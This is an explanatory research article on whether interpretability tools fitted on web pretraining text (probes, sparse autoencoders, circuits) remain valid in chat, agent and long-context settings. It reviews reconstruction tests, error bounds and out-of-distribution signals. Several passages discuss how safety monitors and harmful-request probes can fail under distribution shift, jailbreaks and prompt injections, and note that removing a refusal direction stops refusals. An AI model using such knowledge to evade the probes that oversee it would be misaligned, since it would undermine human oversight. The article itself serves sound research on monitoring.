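# Whether interpretability findings on pretraining text transfer to chat, agentic and long-context deployment

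## Where explanations are fitted and where models are used

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal quantities in a neural network represent which concepts, and which computations turn an input into an output. For large language models, the field has produced detectors that identify harmful requests from the model's internal state, lists of the concepts active on a given word, and diagrams of the computations behind narrow skills. Researchers build most of these tools on web pages or on short sentences written from a template. But people use the models to hold conversations, do software work with tools, and process documents as long as several novels. Separate experiments are needed to find out whether an explanation that holds on web text also holds in these settings.

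A tool's *reference distribution* is the collection of inputs on which its makers fit or score it. The *deployment distribution* is the collection of inputs the model receives in use, including attacks. Any difference between the two is a *distribution shift*.

### From web text to agents

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights until those probabilities fit a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting *base model* continues documents. It may well follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

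Pretraining uses far more tokens than the stages that follow it. For one openly documented family of models, *Olmo 3* (2025) lists up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of more specialised "midtraining", then 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the input the model can handle to about 65,000 tokens. Only that last stage is aimed at long inputs, and it makes up one or two percent of the total.

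Developers then turn the base model into a *chat model* by training it on example conversations. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes this step as a move from predicting raw text to structured exchanges of question and answer. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer. Chat models also use a template, a fixed set of markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, *Feature Drift*, 2026). Ordinary web pages contain no such markers. The two stages can still overlap, however. Galichin and colleagues attribute some unusual results for the Qwen2.5 models to the large amount of conversation already in the base models' training data.

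An agent is a chat model run in a loop. The model writes a command, other software runs it, and the result goes back into the model's input, sometimes hundreds of times. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that in records of such runs, the model's actions alternate with tool responses that are often long and noisy, such as file dumps, test logs and error traces. Much of what an agent processes is therefore tool output, and much of the rest is a *rollout*, text that the model generated itself.

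Input length also differs. A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page lists a context window of 128,000 tokens, and its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 for a 2026 successor.

### Probes, dictionaries and circuits

All three tools describe *activations*, the vectors of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. Most of the work concerns the *residual stream*, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to.

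A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations. Suppose someone wants to catch requests for malware. They collect a few thousand prompts, label each one harmful or harmless, run them all through the model and save the activations from a middle layer. A fitting procedure then looks for a vector of weights, *w*, that separates the labels. In the simplest design that Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a prompt with *n* tokens gets the score

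(1/*n*) × (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ)

where *x*₁ is the activation on the first token, and so on. With *w* = (2, −1) and two tokens whose activations are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the tokens score 5 and 1 and the prompt scores 3. (Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries.) If the score passes a threshold, the operator can block the request or send it for review. The model computes the activations anyway, so running the probe costs very little. The reference distribution here is whatever set of labelled examples the researcher could get, and for a property such as truth that often means statements from a template, along the lines of "The city of Lima is in Peru".

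A *sparse dictionary* needs no labels. It is a long list of directions, a few of which add up to approximate any given activation, and the usual way to obtain one is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the approximation is

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

where *b* is a constant, the *d*'s are the directions and the *f*'s are their strengths on this token, nearly all of them zero. Each entry, with its direction and strength, is a *latent*. On the word "Paris" in a travel article, one latent might respond to French places at strength 8 and another to tourism at strength 3, with everything else silent. The numbers involved are large: *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a research post on a small chat model, works with dictionaries of 32,768 latents, of which some 60 or 70 are active on a typical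 token. Training penalises reconstruction error and the use of many latents at once. As Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies, recovering the structure that the model really uses is a separate matter from doing well on that objective.

Researchers can also change what a model does by adding a direction to its activations or removing it, which is called *steering*. The best-known example uses the *refusal direction*, which researchers compute by averaging a chat model's activations at the end of harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. In some chat models, removing this direction stops refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Researchers can compute the refusal direction without a dictionary, so they can use it to check one.

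A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. For example, a competent model completes "When Anna and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a drink to" with "Anna". A circuit for this skill might include components that register the repeated name, others that suppress it, and others that copy the remaining name to the output. To find these components, researchers write many sentences from the same template, varying the names and objects, and then switch components off or exchange their activations to see which ones change the answer. The template is the reference distribution. A circuit's *faithfulness* is how closely it reproduces what the whole model computes or outputs on given inputs, so a figure measured on one template doesn't show how faithful the circuit is on other wordings.

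### The text behind the dictionaries

Dictionaries need far more text than probes or circuits do, so researchers train them on large public collections. The most common are the Pile, an 800-gigabyte mixture of web pages, books, code and academic papers, and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 400 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. They trained the dictionaries on text similar to the pretraining data of an earlier Gemma model and, unless they note otherwise, evaluated them on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens from the same source.

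Dictionaries are often fitted on web text even when the model is a chat model. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) describes a dictionary fitted on 120 million tokens of OpenWebText for a chat version of Gemma. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) also uses OpenWebText, in sequences of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, for three chat models from different developers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fitted a dictionary for GPT-4o on pretraining text with a context of 1,024 tokens, under one percent of the 128,000 the model accepts.

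Even the choice between two collections of web text affects the resulting dictionary. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares dictionaries for the same very small model, Pythia-70m, and finds both similarities and differences between their latents. One comparison is hard to interpret because it uses 100 million tokens of RedPajama in sequences of 256 and 8.2 billion tokens of the Pile in sequences of 2,049. A fairer comparison, between RedPajama and OpenWebText at 100 million tokens each, also shows differences.

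### How the tools are scored

*Explained variance* measures how well a dictionary reconstructs activations, compared with always predicting the average activation. If predicting the average gives a squared error of 50 and the dictionary's reconstruction gives 10, the explained variance is 1 − 10/50 = 80 percent. Some authors, including Lieberum and colleagues, instead report the unexplained share, which here is 20 percent.

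*Loss recovered* measures how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions. A model's loss is averaged over tokens and is lower when the model gives the true next token a higher probability. If the loss is 2.0 with the real activations, 10.0 with the activations deleted, and 2.4 with the dictionary's reconstruction in their place, the loss recovered is (10.0 − 2.4)/(10.0 − 2.0) = 95 percent.

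That figure overstates the dictionary's quality, because deleting the residual stream at a middle layer damages a model so badly that almost any sensible substitute recovers most of the loss. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a dictionary fitted on the Pile recovers 95.07 percent of the loss on chat data but still raises the loss by 0.502. That increase multiplies perplexity by about 1.65, as if the model were choosing among 65 percent more tokens at each step. Lieberum and colleagues avoid this problem by using the increase in loss as their main measure. Both measures still average over all tokens, and a safety question may depend on very few of them.

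Researchers commonly summarize a detector's performance with *AUROC*, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two harmful requests score 9 and 4 and two harmless ones score 6 and 2. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 3/4 = 0.75. This calculation doesn't use a threshold, but an operator has to pick one and deal with the resulting alarms. Gao (2026) builds the argument of *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* on this difference.

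At a threshold of 5, the same detector flags one of the two harmless requests, a *false positive rate* of 50 percent, and misses one of the two harmful ones, a *false negative rate* of 50 percent. If longer prompts raise every score by 4, the harmful requests score 13 and 8 and the harmless ones 10 and 6. The AUROC is still 0.75, but at the old threshold the detector now flags every request, so its false positive rate is 100 percent. A detector's AUROC can therefore stay the same in a new setting even when its old threshold no longer separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

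False alarms also accumulate over an agent's run. Gao considers a monitor with a 5 percent false positive rate per check. If a harmless task involves ten checks and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

### Five changes that go by the name of transfer

When a paper reports that a tool "transfers", the word can mean that the tool still works after any one of five changes, and evidence about one change is weak evidence about the others.

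The model can change while the text stays the same, as when researchers fit a dictionary on a base model and apply it to the chat model derived from that base model. Galichin and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the data. They score each base-model dictionary on the base model with web text, then on the base model with conversations, then on the chat model with conversations, so each step changes only the text or only the model. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* mostly holds the chat model fixed and varies the text, and the post warns readers not to confuse this with earlier work by the same authors, which did the reverse.

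The topic or format of the text can change. Lieberum and colleagues scored their dictionaries on different parts of the Pile and got the best results on formulaic mathematics problems and the worst on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because the training text was mostly English. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* examines whether a model recognises that a question has an answer, and reports that dictionary latents transfer inconsistently from one set of questions to another. The format can also change while the content stays the same. To make their chat-model dictionaries, Lieberum and colleagues wrapped ordinary pretraining documents in the chat template, so a dictionary described as "trained on the chat model" may have been fitted without any conversations.

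Inputs in deployment can be longer than those used for fitting, which could weaken the averaging probe described above. A harmful passage of 50 tokens makes up a quarter of a 200-token prompt but one two-thousandth of a 100,000-token prompt, and its share of the score shrinks in proportion. For dictionaries, Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error in the residual stream rises with position in the sequence and then gradually levels off. Their sequences ended at 1,024 tokens, so we can only guess what happens at token 100,000.

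An attacker can choose inputs to defeat the model or its monitor. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, and a prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model processes, such as a web page. An attacker who can keep trying will look for inputs on which a tool fails, so average accuracy is a poor guide to how the tool performs under attack. Kramár and colleagues kept known jailbreaks and automated attacks out of their training data and used them only in the final test.

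Finally, the model's input during a rollout can include tool results and its own earlier outputs, whereas people wrote the words in web text. An early mistake by the model then becomes part of the input for everything after it. Gao's main agent experiment measures activations at the model's first step after a tool result containing an injected instruction, a situation with no close counterpart in the Pile.

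A coding agent can combine all of these changes. For example, it can be a chat model that is 200,000 tokens into a session of its own commands and error logs, one of which contains a planted instruction. If a probe fails there, we cannot tell from the failure alone which change caused it.

### Three positions

Researchers disagree about what this implies, partly because they measure different things. Some think tools fitted on web text can mostly be reused. Galichin and colleagues argue for a version of this view, reasoning that chat training largely changes when a model's existing concepts become active and adds few new ones.

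Another view is that interpretability tools need refitting on data from the target setting, because a dictionary may reconstruct activations well on average and still lack the concept someone cares about. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* recommends considering refitting whenever a ready-made dictionary fails on a safety-relevant task.

The most demanding position is that no fitted tool counts as valid, whatever its training data, until someone has tested it under the conditions in which it will run, with the same kind of input, a threshold fixed in advance, and a stated limit on false alarms. Gao states this most plainly, holding that a good probe score does not by itself establish a valid alarm.

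## What theory predicts when the inputs change

Elementary probability supports part of Gao's position. A tool's good average score on the reference distribution limits its error in deployment only if the reference and deployment distributions overlap closely, and in many realistic cases the score sets no limit.

### What an average score guarantees

Write P(*x*) for the probability of an input *x* under the reference distribution, Q(*x*) for its probability in deployment, and *e*(*x*) for the tool's error on it. For a probe, *e*(*x*) might be 1 when the probe misclassifies the prompt and 0 otherwise. For a dictionary it might be the squared reconstruction error. The average errors are then

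reference error: ε = sum over all *x* of P(*x*) × *e*(*x*)

deployment error = sum over all *x* of Q(*x*) × *e*(*x*)

Multiplying and dividing each term of the second sum by P(*x*) changes nothing, so

deployment error = sum over all *x* of P(*x*) × [Q(*x*)/P(*x*)] × *e*(*x*)

This is the reference error with each input weighted by the *density ratio* Q(*x*)/P(*x*), which is how many times more common the input is in deployment. If no ratio exceeds some number W, replacing every ratio with W cannot make the sum smaller, so the deployment error is at most W × ε.

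Suppose the reference text is 98 percent prose and 2 percent code, and a tool errs on 0.5 percent of the prose and 10 percent of the code. Its average error is 0.69 percent. A coding assistant might receive 20 percent prose and 80 percent code. On that mix, the same tool errs 8.1 percent of the time, nearly twelve times as often. The largest density ratio is 0.8/0.02 = 40, so the upper bound on the error is 40 × 0.69 = 27.6 percent.

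Real shifts can be much worse than this. If an input never occurs in the reference distribution, P(*x*) is zero and no finite W exists. An example is text containing chat-template markers, for a dictionary fitted on ordinary web pages. Length also matters, because the ratio for a sequence is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If every token is 1 percent more likely in deployment, given the tokens before it, the ratio for 1,000 tokens is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000.

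The derivation also assumes that *e*(*x*) stays fixed. Training a base model into a chat model changes its activations on the same text, which changes the tool's error. The bound therefore applies only when the data changes and the model stays the same.

A similar problem arises within a single distribution. Let a slice of the inputs, such as requests for malware, have frequency *p*. If the error is *e*₁ inside the slice and *e*₂ outside it, then ε = *p* × *e*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *e*₂. The second term can't be negative, so *e*₁ is at most ε/*p*. (This is the density-ratio bound for a deployment that consists only of the slice, where every ratio is 1/*p*.)

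If a tool's average error is 1 percent and a slice makes up 20 percent of the inputs, the error inside the slice is at most 5 percent. If the slice is malware requests and makes up 0.1 percent of the inputs, the bound is 1,000 percent, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent. The tool could fail on every malware request, and those failures would be only a tenth of its errors. The average error would have to be below 0.01 percent to guarantee, on its own, an error below 10 percent on malware requests. Scoring the slice separately is much easier, provided someone can collect enough examples to set a threshold.

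Both bounds describe the worst case, and a tool may do far better, but such gaps do appear in experiments. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compares small transformers trained on balanced brackets and on code completion with simplified versions made by clustering activations or reducing their dimensions. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on familiar kinds of input than on inputs designed to test generalisation. Some failed to generalise when the original did, and others generalised better than the original, which is also a failure if the aim is to explain the original. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of how models change during training, argues that an explanation should predict when a model will generalise and when it will fail.

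### Why rare concepts get no latent

For sparse dictionaries, theory also suggests which slices will suffer. A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and training averages its two penalties, for reconstruction error and for activity, over all tokens. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out the best way to spend the latents under some simplifying assumptions. Concept *i* is present on a fraction *p*ᵢ of the data, always at strength 1, and its direction is at right angles to all the others. Without a latent for the concept, the dictionary incurs an error of 1 each time it occurs. With one, it reconstructs the concept perfectly and incurs only the sparsity penalty, λ. Adding the latent therefore reduces the average loss by

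*p*ᵢ × (1 − λ)

If the sparsity penalty λ is 0.1, a latent for a concept present on 1 percent of tokens lowers the average loss by 0.009, while a latent for a concept present on one token in a million lowers it by 0.0000009. The loss is therefore lowest when a dictionary's N latents represent the N most frequent concepts. However common a concept is, it gets no latent if it changes the activations so weakly that representing it would reduce the reconstruction error by less than the added penalty. A concept's importance for safety doesn't affect the loss.

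Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found a very similar pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a publicly available chat model from Anthropic. They fitted dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents and looked for latents specific to particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Nearly all concepts that appeared often in the training text had one. The chance that a concept had its own latent passed 50 percent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of "alive" latents, meaning those that ever became active on a large sample. The largest dictionary had about 12 million alive latents. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion. Claude could list every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60 percent of them.

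The choice of training text therefore matters. A concept might occur once in 50 million tokens of web text but once in a thousand tokens of conversation. A dictionary of that size fitted on web text will probably have no latent for the concept, even though its frequency in conversation is far above the threshold. Refusal might be such a concept, and researchers have used the refusal direction to check.

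There are two reasons for caution here. First, Templeton and colleagues fitted their dictionaries on text very similar to Claude's own pretraining data, so they couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency matters because it affects what the dictionary learns or because it affects what the model learns. Second, the reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. As they point out, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A researcher searching for a single New York City latent would miss this, but a classifier trained on all the latents might detect it.

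The simple model may be too optimistic in other respects. Some concepts take up several dimensions, and a dictionary can keep reducing its loss by adding latents for one common concept of this kind. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary with 100 million latents represented only 3 million concepts. They don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way, and the waste largely disappeared in their tests on toy shapes that also varied in size.

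Rare concepts are also slow to learn, since a dictionary gets few chances to adjust a direction that seldom occurs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which uses bird photographs, attributes the lack of a latent for purple underparts to the very small number of birds that have them. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised dictionaries to represent rare concepts better. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) instead change the training rule so that rare and common concepts learn at the same local rate. After about 6 million training tokens, their dictionary for a Gemma 2 model matched those released by Lieberum and colleagues, which were trained on 8 billion, on a probing benchmark. Some of the difficulty with rare concepts may therefore come from the usual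 training methods, although any dictionary of fixed size still has to leave something out.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

A tool can also fail when every concept in the input is familiar, if the concepts appear together in a new way. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) study this failure in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, starting from *superposition*, the idea that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap. The overlap is workable if only a few concepts are active at once, but it makes them harder to read from the activations. For a million concepts with 100 active at a time, they estimate that nonlinear methods need about 920 dimensions and linear ones about 20,000, while a typical model has around 4,000.

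A version of their smallest example shows how a linear probe can fail. Suppose activations have two dimensions and there are three concepts, danger, politeness and code, with directions (2, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each concept has a strength between 0 and 1, and at most two are active at once. The training data contains danger with politeness, and politeness with code, but never danger with code. The probe should flag any input where danger is above 0.5.

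On the training data, one linear score does this perfectly:

score = (first coordinate + 0.58 × second coordinate)/2

Politeness adds nothing to this score because its two coordinates cancel out, so the score on polite requests equals the strength of danger. Code lowers the score by half its strength, which does no harm in training because code never appears with danger there. A new input with danger and code both at 0.8 has an activation of (1.2, −0.69) and a score of 0.4, so the probe misses it. If all strengths between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the formula in the paper gives an accuracy of 75 percent on the new combination, down from 100 percent. The probe misses half of the dangerous inputs and makes no other errors.

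The activation still contains enough information to identify the active concepts. Of the three possible pairs, only danger and code can produce (1.2, −0.69) with positive strengths, at 0.8 each. A method that knows the three directions and looks for the sparsest fit to each input can find this pair even if it has never seen the combination. Barin-Pacela and colleagues do this with FISTA, a standard algorithm that starts with all strengths at zero and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty.

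An SAE computes every strength in one pass instead of searching, using an encoder that is usually a single linear layer followed by a threshold. This is *amortised* inference, in which the encoder reuses what it learned in training rather than running a new search for each input. The *amortisation gap* is the difference between the encoder's answer and the best sparse answer. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that, under standard conditions, such an encoder always has a gap when there are more concepts than dimensions and at least two concepts can be active together.

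A more powerful encoder doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a toy example with three concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer to the encoder. It then recovered the training combinations almost perfectly, but still encoded every example of the new combination as one of them.

Their main simulations use between 50 and 10,000 concepts. In training, the target concept appears only with concepts from the first half of the list, and in the test only with concepts from the second half. They measure how well the inferred strengths correlate with the true ones, and train the same simple classifier on each method's output to predict whether the target is above 0.5. With the true directions, FISTA reached a correlation of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations at every size, and the classifier was about 97 percent accurate on new ones at every size, so new combinations are not inherently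 too hard.

In practice, though, nobody has the true directions. With directions taken from a trained SAE, FISTA did little better than the SAE's own encoder, and both had correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.4. An older method, which alternates between inferring strengths and updating directions, reached 0.75 to 0.95 where it worked. The paper concludes that the dictionary is a bigger problem than the encoder. More data didn't help the SAEs much. With 100 concepts, the older method's correlation rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000, while two SAE designs were still at 0.35 to 0.45 with 100,000.

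One exception to these results is that Top-K SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active, learned good directions when there were only 100 concepts. With 5,000 concepts, neither the SAEs nor the older method found the right directions, and only about 3 percent of the latents that a Top-K SAE activated were correct. In the largest simulations, a plain linear probe predicted the label better than the older method, so the advice in the paper's title to stop probing seems premature.

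The differences are small on real activations. Across eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8 percent for the older method, 95.6 percent for a linear probe and 94.6 percent for a Top-K SAE. The training and test texts came from the same distributions, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language. The experiment shows that inference on each input is practical with 16,384 latents, but it doesn't test the failure studied in the simulations.

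### Extra latents as a warning signal

A dictionary's own output might show when it fits new inputs badly. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple children's stories without typos, and fitted dictionaries on the same stories. They then added typos. The number of different latents active over a passage rose almost steadily with the share of misspelled words, and was nearly 30 percent higher when every word had a typo. Reconstruction error also rose.

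They combine the two signals in an "energy score":

energy = (reconstruction error)/*s* + *f*₁ log((1 − *p*₁)/*p*₁) + *f*₂ log((1 − *p*₂)/*p*₂) + …

Here *s* is the median reconstruction error on the training data, *f*ᵢ is the strength of latent *i*, and *p*ᵢ is how often that latent is active in training. Rarer latents add more, so at strength 1, a latent active 10 percent of the time adds about 2.2 and one active 0.1 percent of the time adds about 6.9.

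The score detects large shifts very well and small ones moderately well. Its AUROC for separating clean stories from altered ones was 0.999 when 80 percent of words had typos and 0.815 when 20 percent did. Most of this signal is available from a simpler method that needs no dictionary, since the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far an activation lies from the training data, reached 0.982 and 0.762.

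Suresh and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with a dictionary fitted on real chatbot conversations. On a multiple-choice test built to avoid questions the model had already seen, typos in 75 percent of words reduced its accuracy from 53.7 to 46.3 percent and increased the number of active latents by about 10 percent. This result is harder to interpret than the one with stories, where the small GPT-2 read text one character at a time. In Llama, a typo can also change how a word splits into tokens, which may itself activate more latents.

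The warning is weak for jailbreaks. The team ran 9,938 jailbreak prompts on Llama, and 46 percent succeeded. Successful prompts activated more latents on their last token, but a detector based on the number of extra latents told successes from failures with only 67.8 percent accuracy, compared with 54 percent for assuming that every attack fails. Every prompt in this comparison was an attack, so it can't measure the detector's false positive rate on ordinary conversations.

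False alarms could be common, because unusual text is often harmless. In the GPT-2 experiment, the average energy was 600 for Shakespeare, 569 for stories with typos in half their words, and 528 for clean stories. The method also needs a dictionary whose number of active latents can vary, so the team left out Top-K designs. A low score is only weak reassurance because, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues note, a dictionary can reconstruct an activation well using the wrong latents, which makes the interpretation wrong however small the error.

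### From simulations to real chat models

None of this gives the size of the loss in a real chat model. Calculating a useful bound would require knowing how much more common each kind of input is in deployment, and nobody can list the kinds in advance. In the simulations, researchers choose the number of concepts, draw their directions at random and withhold some combinations. A real model learns its directions, and it may learn to separate the directions of concepts that often occur together. It is also trained on trillions of tokens, in which many unusual pairs of concepts will have occurred at least a few times, and a combination that is rare in training may cause much less trouble than one that is absent.

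The simulations also leave out chat training. Barin-Pacela and colleagues keep the directions fixed and change only which concepts occur together, but chat training could move the directions, create new ones or change when existing ones become active. The theory can't predict which of these happens.

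## Reconstruction tests of base-model dictionaries in chat models

Researchers can measure how much chat training disturbs a dictionary without identifying which directions moved. They insert a dictionary fitted on the base model into the chat model and measure how much worse the chat model then predicts text. In most models, predictions worsen only slightly more than with a dictionary fitted on the chat model itself. But many of these tests use web text. In the study that most later work builds on, switching from web text to the chat model's own answers did more damage than switching from the base model to the chat model.

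### The splice-in test

To test a dictionary for layer 16 of a 32-layer model, for example, researchers run the chat model on a passage of text up to that layer. They replace each token's activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, run the remaining layers on the reconstructions, and record the next-token loss. Researchers call this *splicing* the dictionary into the model.

The resulting loss means little by itself, so researchers also run the same passage with the real activations, with the activations set to zero, and with a dictionary fitted on the chat model. The first two runs are used to calculate loss recovered. The third is the fairest comparison for transfer, because every dictionary raises the loss somewhat, even in the model it was fitted on, and only the additional increase counts against the base model's dictionary.

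Splicing and explained variance also weigh errors differently. Explained variance counts every error by its size, but an error in a direction that later layers don't use leaves the loss after splicing unchanged. A dictionary can therefore score well on one measure and badly on the other.

### The founding result

The founding result dates from July 2024 and comes from the team that afterwards wrote *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. The team took the base and chat versions of three models and fitted a dictionary on a middle layer of each version, always using the Pile. Their main example is Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents at layer 16. These are the results for the chat version, Mistral-7B-Instruct, on passages from the Pile and on answers that the model wrote itself:

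| Text | Dictionary fitted on | Loss with real activations | Loss with dictionary | Loss recovered | Explained variance | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | chat model | 1.70 | 1.78 | 99.0% | 69.2% | 101 |
| The Pile | base model | 1.70 | 1.80 | 98.9% | 60.9% | 126 |
| Own answers | chat model | 0.16 | 0.46 | 97.7% | 54.4% | 168 |
| Own answers | base model | 0.16 | 0.49 | 97.4% | 49.7% | 190 |

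On the Pile, deleting the activations raises the loss to 10.37. The base dictionary therefore recovers (10.37 − 1.80)/(10.37 − 1.70) = 8.57/8.67 of the loss, just under 99 percent. The chat dictionary recovers 8.59/8.67, just over 99 percent. Dividing by 8.67 reduces the 0.02 difference in loss between the dictionaries to about 0.2 percentage points of loss recovered.

The base dictionary does moderately worse than the chat dictionary on both measures. The unexplained share of variance rises from 30.8 percent with the chat dictionary to 39.1 percent with the base dictionary, a relative increase of 27 percent. The unrecovered share of the loss rises from 0.99 to 1.15 percent, a relative increase of 16 percent. The base dictionary's headline figures, 99 percent of loss recovered and 61 percent of variance explained, look so far apart mainly because the chat dictionary's own scores are 99 and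 69 percent.

The base dictionary also activates more latents per token in the chat model (126) than in the base model (95). Suresh and colleagues treat that kind of increase as a sign of unfamiliar input. Transfer is worse in the other direction. In the base model, the chat dictionary raises the loss by 0.28, compared with 0.12 for the base dictionary.

In Qwen1.5 0.5B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, the chat dictionary explains more of the variance in the chat model's activations than the base dictionary does (76.1 percent against 59.2 percent), but it also raises the loss more (0.43 against 0.24). The base dictionary is therefore the better choice for preserving the model's predictions, and the chat dictionary is better for describing its activations accurately.

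The last two rows of the table change the text as well. The team gave Mistral-7B-Instruct about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and generated answers by always choosing the most probable next token. They then spliced in the dictionaries only at the positions of the answer. Moving from the Pile to these answers lowered the chat dictionary's explained variance by 14.8 points, while switching from the chat dictionary to the base dictionary on the Pile lowered it by 8.3 points. Changing the text therefore did more damage than changing the model the dictionary was trained on. Neither dictionary had been trained on conversations.

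The sample of fifty instructions is small, and the losses in the two halves of the table are hard to compare. The model predicts its own most probable answers very well, so its loss on them started at 0.16 and nearly tripled with either dictionary. On the users' instructions, splicing in the base dictionary left the loss unchanged, and splicing in the chat dictionary lowered it slightly. The losses on instructions are not evidence of either dictionary's quality, because chat training doesn't teach a model to predict what users write.

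### When the base dictionary fails

The base dictionary failed to transfer to the third model, Google's Gemma v1 2B. Splicing it into the chat model raised loss on the Pile from 3.13 to 10.12, while the chat model's own dictionary raised it only to 3.19. The base dictionary's explained variance was −1,499 percent, so its reconstruction error was about 16 times that of always predicting the average activation. The team found that chat training had made unusually large changes to this model's weights, and thinks this explains the result.

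If so, comparing the two models, which takes little compute, might show in advance whether a dictionary will transfer. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project, tested this on models that other developers had trained further on mathematics and on Python code. It first compared activations on the same tokens using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The average was 0.96 between Mistral-7B and its mathematics version, and 0.67 between Gemma 2B and its Python version, which had gone through chat training before the Python training.

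The dictionary results were consistent with this check. The Mistral dictionary raised the loss by 0.15 in the base model and 0.16 in the mathematics model, although its explained variance fell from 68 to 58 percent. The Gemma dictionary raised the loss by 0.51 in the base model and 4.21 in the Python model. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, but the check takes minutes and needs no dictionary.

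The project also compared how strongly each latent activated in the base and chat models. The average correlation was 0.96 in Mistral and 0.39 in Gemma, although about a tenth of Gemma's latents had correlations above 0.8. Some latents may therefore remain usable in a model where the dictionary as a whole has failed, but nobody on the project read their activations to check.

All these comparisons used the text the dictionaries were trained on, so they isolate the effect of changing the model. They did not test how the dictionaries perform when the mathematics model solves mathematics problems or the Python model writes Python.

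### The tokens left out of the average

The original result depends on excluding activations whose norm (length) exceeded a threshold. The team removed them because a base dictionary reconstructs them very badly in the chat model, and substituting those reconstructions disrupts all later computation. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, these activations came from about 0.2 percent of the tokens. Just over half of those tokens were the marker that opens every input, and nearly all the others were newlines.

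Including those tokens again raises the base dictionary's average squared error in Mistral-7B-Instruct from 1,327 to 724,350 and lowers its explained variance from 60.9 to 32.2 percent, but the loss rises only from 1.80 to 1.84. The effect is larger in Qwen, where explained variance drops to −160 percent. There, the base dictionary raises the loss by 0.70 instead of 0.24, so it no longer has an advantage over the chat dictionary.

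These tokens are few, but the model depends on them. Their activations contain a few enormous values that barely depend on the input, and other tokens attend to them by default. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that in most layers of GPT-2 small, activations at the first position are more than ten times as long as those at other positions. Dictionaries reconstruct these activations very accurately relative to their size, but replacing them with their reconstructions harms the model's predictions more than doing the same for other tokens.

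Fine-tuning a base-model dictionary on the chat model's activations recovers most of the lost reconstruction quality. The July 2024 team continued training the Mistral base dictionary on 5 million activations from the chat model, compared with the 800 million tokens used to fit a dictionary from scratch. With no tokens filtered out, the loss fell from 1.84 to 1.81 and explained variance rose from 32.2 to 65.4 percent, close to the chat dictionary's 1.78 and 69.4 percent. The fine-tuned dictionary also used fewer latents per token than the chat dictionary (86 against 101). However, the fine-tuning text was again the Pile, so the fine-tuning corrected for the change of model, not for a change of text. The team also did not check whether the fine-tuned latents were as easy to interpret.

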